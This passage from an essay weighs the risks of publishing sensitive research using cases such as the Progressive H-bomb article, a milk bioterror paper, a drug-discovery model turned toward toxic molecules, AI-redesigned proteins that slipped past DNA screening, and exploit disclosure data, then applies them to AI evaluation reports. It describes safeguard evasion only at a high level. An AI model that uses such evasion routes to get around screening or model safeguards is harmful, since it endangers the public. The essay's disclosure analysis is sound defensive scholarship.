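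A late objection can also show malicious readers which approaches experts consider dangerous, as Lewis and colleagues warn. This happened in 1979, when the American government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. Morland had worked from public information and interviews, and going to court implied that he had got something right. A retired government physicist thought people would have quickly forgotten the article if officials had answered the magazine's request to check it with their usual "no comment".

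Some dairies responded to the milk paper by heating milk for longer and at higher temperatures than the law required, according to the summary of a later study reproduced in barfblog's *Responding to bioterror concerns by increasing milk pasteurization temperature would increase estimated*. The study also estimated that the higher temperatures would increase deaths from listeriosis, a foodborne infection. So the paper led to precautions, as Alberts had hoped, but it isn't clear that they made people safer overall.

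No one appears to have carried out the attack that Wein and Liu described. Theirs is the only one of the five main cases here in which the authors published the sensitive analysis in full.

Journal editors had used the "already public" argument a few years earlier, after Australian researchers accidentally made a mouse virus that killed even vaccinated mice. The editors decided that the crucial elements had appeared elsewhere and that one more article would make little difference when so much dangerous information was available. Some experts later credited the paper with encouraging work on drugs against smallpox. But one of the researchers, Ian Ramshaw, came to think the research should never have started.

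### A drug-discovery model turned toward toxic molecules

Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) published an early report on a dangerous AI capability, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. Two of them worked at a small American company whose software proposes new molecules for medicines and normally avoids toxic ones. For a Swiss conference on the misuse of new technology, they had the software look for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that scored above their chosen threshold. These included known chemical weapons that hadn't been in the training data and new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic.

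The company had trained the software on public data, and similar programs were free to download. The researchers added a list of molecules and a demonstration that the idea worked on a computer. They published the demonstration but withheld the list. They didn't make any of the molecules, so the toxicity figures were only predictions.

No government seems to have tried to stop the paper, and the disagreement was mostly about how much it mattered. Anyone looking for a toxic chemical can already find plenty in the literature. The hard part is obtaining materials, making the chemical safely and using it, so even the full list would not have helped most attackers.

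The idea behind the demonstration is harder to withhold than the molecules, because it can be stated in one sentence. A chemist who already used such software could easily have thought of it. Someone new to the idea would learn from the headlines that it could be done, and redacting the paper could have prevented that only by removing the finding. Nobody has publicly linked the paper to an attempt to make a weapon.

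### Tests of DNA screening

Many companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer is asking for something dangerous. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used AI tools to generate more than 70,000 redesigned versions of 72 harmful proteins, and tested whether four such screening programs would recognize them. Some of the programs missed many of the redesigned proteins.

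The protein sequences and the design tools were already public. The researchers added the finding that the screening had a gap, and data showing exactly where it was. An attacker could learn which designs had got through only from the data, so the finding and the data called for different treatment.

Before publishing, the researchers told the developers of the screening software, who had time to improve it. The updated programs caught about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to still work. The researchers worked only on computers and made none of the proteins.

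The researchers raised the security concern themselves. They published the main findings in *Science* and gave the sensitive data to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit that decides who may see it. The journal agreed to this, although journals usually want authors to share their data openly. Other scientists can apply for access to check the work, which avoids some of the harm from full secrecy, but the arrangement depends on the nonprofit judging applicants well. No one has publicly reported any misuse of the paper, but the data have been restricted since publication and the paper is only about a year old.

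Journalists have used a similar approach without any formal system. Boyd describes a 2005 ABC News investigation of security at research reactors on 25 university campuses. Six weeks before the broadcast, the reporters told the universities and the government what they had found, which gave the reactors' operators time to improve security.

Telling defenders first doesn't help if they do nothing. In 2003 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, published a report on weaknesses in the licensing of radioactive materials. Four years later, its investigators found that the weaknesses were still there.

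### What happens after people disclose software flaws

In software security, researchers can count attacks before and after a disclosure because each publicly known flaw gets its own identification number, and antivirus programs on millions of computers record the malicious files they find.

In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitraş (2012) searched data from 11 million computers for files that exploited software flaws before the flaws were publicly disclosed. They found 18 such flaws, including 11 that nobody had known were exploited before disclosure. Attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks increased by a factor of up to 100,000.

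That is the clearest evidence in any of these fields that attacks can increase sharply after publication. It also fits the idea that how much publication adds depends on the reader, since a few attackers already knew about each flaw and many more started using it once it was public.

That figure is the largest increase, however, and some flaws had much smaller ones. There were often very few attacks before disclosure, so even a small increase looks large by comparison. Disclosure also usually comes with a fix, so many of the later attacks must have failed against updated computers. And the study covers only flaws that attackers used, so it can't show how often disclosure leads to no attacks.

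More recent figures suggest that attackers have become faster. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported in *How Low Can You Go?* (2024) that attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a flaw in 2018 and 2019, but only five in 2023. These averages also leave out the many flaws that nobody exploits.

A working exploit, meaning a program that takes advantage of a flaw, helps an attacker more directly than a test score does. Someone can copy an exploit and run it without understanding it, see within seconds whether it worked, and try it on thousands of computers at almost no cost. Someone who reads that a model scored 61% on a virology test still has to get help from the model and do the physical work.

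The software figures are therefore barely relevant to tables of scores or redacted sample questions. They are more relevant if an evaluation report includes a reliable way to get past a model's safeguards, because readers could copy and try it immediately. They also support the Frontier Model Forum's advice to delay publishing a model's specific vulnerabilities.

### How far the comparisons carry over

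| Case | Closest part of an evaluation report | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nth Country Experiment | A complete expert answer, with its sources | Reports almost never include one, and nuclear material is unusually hard to get |
| Gorman's map | Tasks chosen to cover a whole path to harm | The map identified real places, while tasks only name skills |
| Milk supply paper | A threat model with estimates of harm | Dairies could change how they processed milk, but many biological threats have no quick fix |
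| Toxic molecules | A finding about a model, with its outputs withheld | The scores were computer predictions, with no human comparison |
| DNA screening | A report on a safeguard that fails | Only a few developers had to make the repair |
| Software exploits | A working way past a model's safeguards | Most reports contain nothing that a reader can run |

The last two of the five main cases are the closest to AI evaluation reports, since they are themselves reports on what AI tools can do. In both, the researchers could separate a finding useful to the public from a file useful mainly to an attacker. Evaluators can usually separate scores from rubrics in the same way.

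The nuclear design and the fiber maps best support the claim that assembling public information creates something new. But specialists spent years on them, and the results were specific enough to act on. An evaluation report that lists three tasks and explains in a sentence why each one matters involves much less assembly. The comparison fits a full rubric or a detailed threat model better, because these may contain months of expert work.

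Both cases also come from a time when people had to find and read the sources themselves. AI models can now do part of that work, so a published collection of facts probably saves an attacker less time than it would have in 1964 or 2003.

### Why the absence of known misuse is weak evidence

Nobody has documented a serious attack that depended on any of the five main publications, which is weak evidence for the skeptics' view.

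One reason is that the authors or the authorities withheld the most sensitive material in four of the five cases. No attacks have used Gorman's detailed results or the list of toxic molecules, but that doesn't show what would have happened if they had been public. The milk paper is the only real test of what happens after publication.

Attempts at mass-casualty attacks are also rare, and investigators may never learn what an attacker read. Suppose a report really is dangerous. Let $m$ be the chance that someone misuses it within ten years, and $d$ the chance that investigators then trace the misuse to the report. The chance of hearing about no misuse is

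$$1 - md$$

If $m$ were 10% and $d$ were 20%, both invented figures, there would be a 98% chance of hearing nothing even if the report were dangerous. If a harmless report always produces silence, someone who initially put the chance of danger at 50% should lower it only to about 49.5% after hearing nothing.

Software is different because both chances can be high. If $m$ and $d$ are each 90%, the chance of hearing nothing about a dangerous disclosure is 19%. Ten years of hearing nothing would then lower the same person's estimate from 50% to about 16%.

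Attackers read official assessments. In 2010 an al-Qaeda affiliate published an account of its attempt to blow up two cargo planes, and Boyd notes that the account referred to a Government Accountability Office report on cargo inspection. This shows that the group knew about the report, but not that the report helped. The group could have cited it afterwards to make the plot look well researched.

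Boyd concludes that people should judge the danger of a publication by reasoning about it in advance, because one spectacular attack could outweigh a long record without one. This somewhat undervalues the record, which can't rule out a rare catastrophe but is decent evidence that publishing a weakness doesn't usually lead to an attack. Boyd observes that after 2001 people publicly identified weaknesses in countless targets that terrorists then didn't attack. The few plots that did occur, such as a 2009 plan to bomb the New York subway, needed no special knowledge of security gaps.
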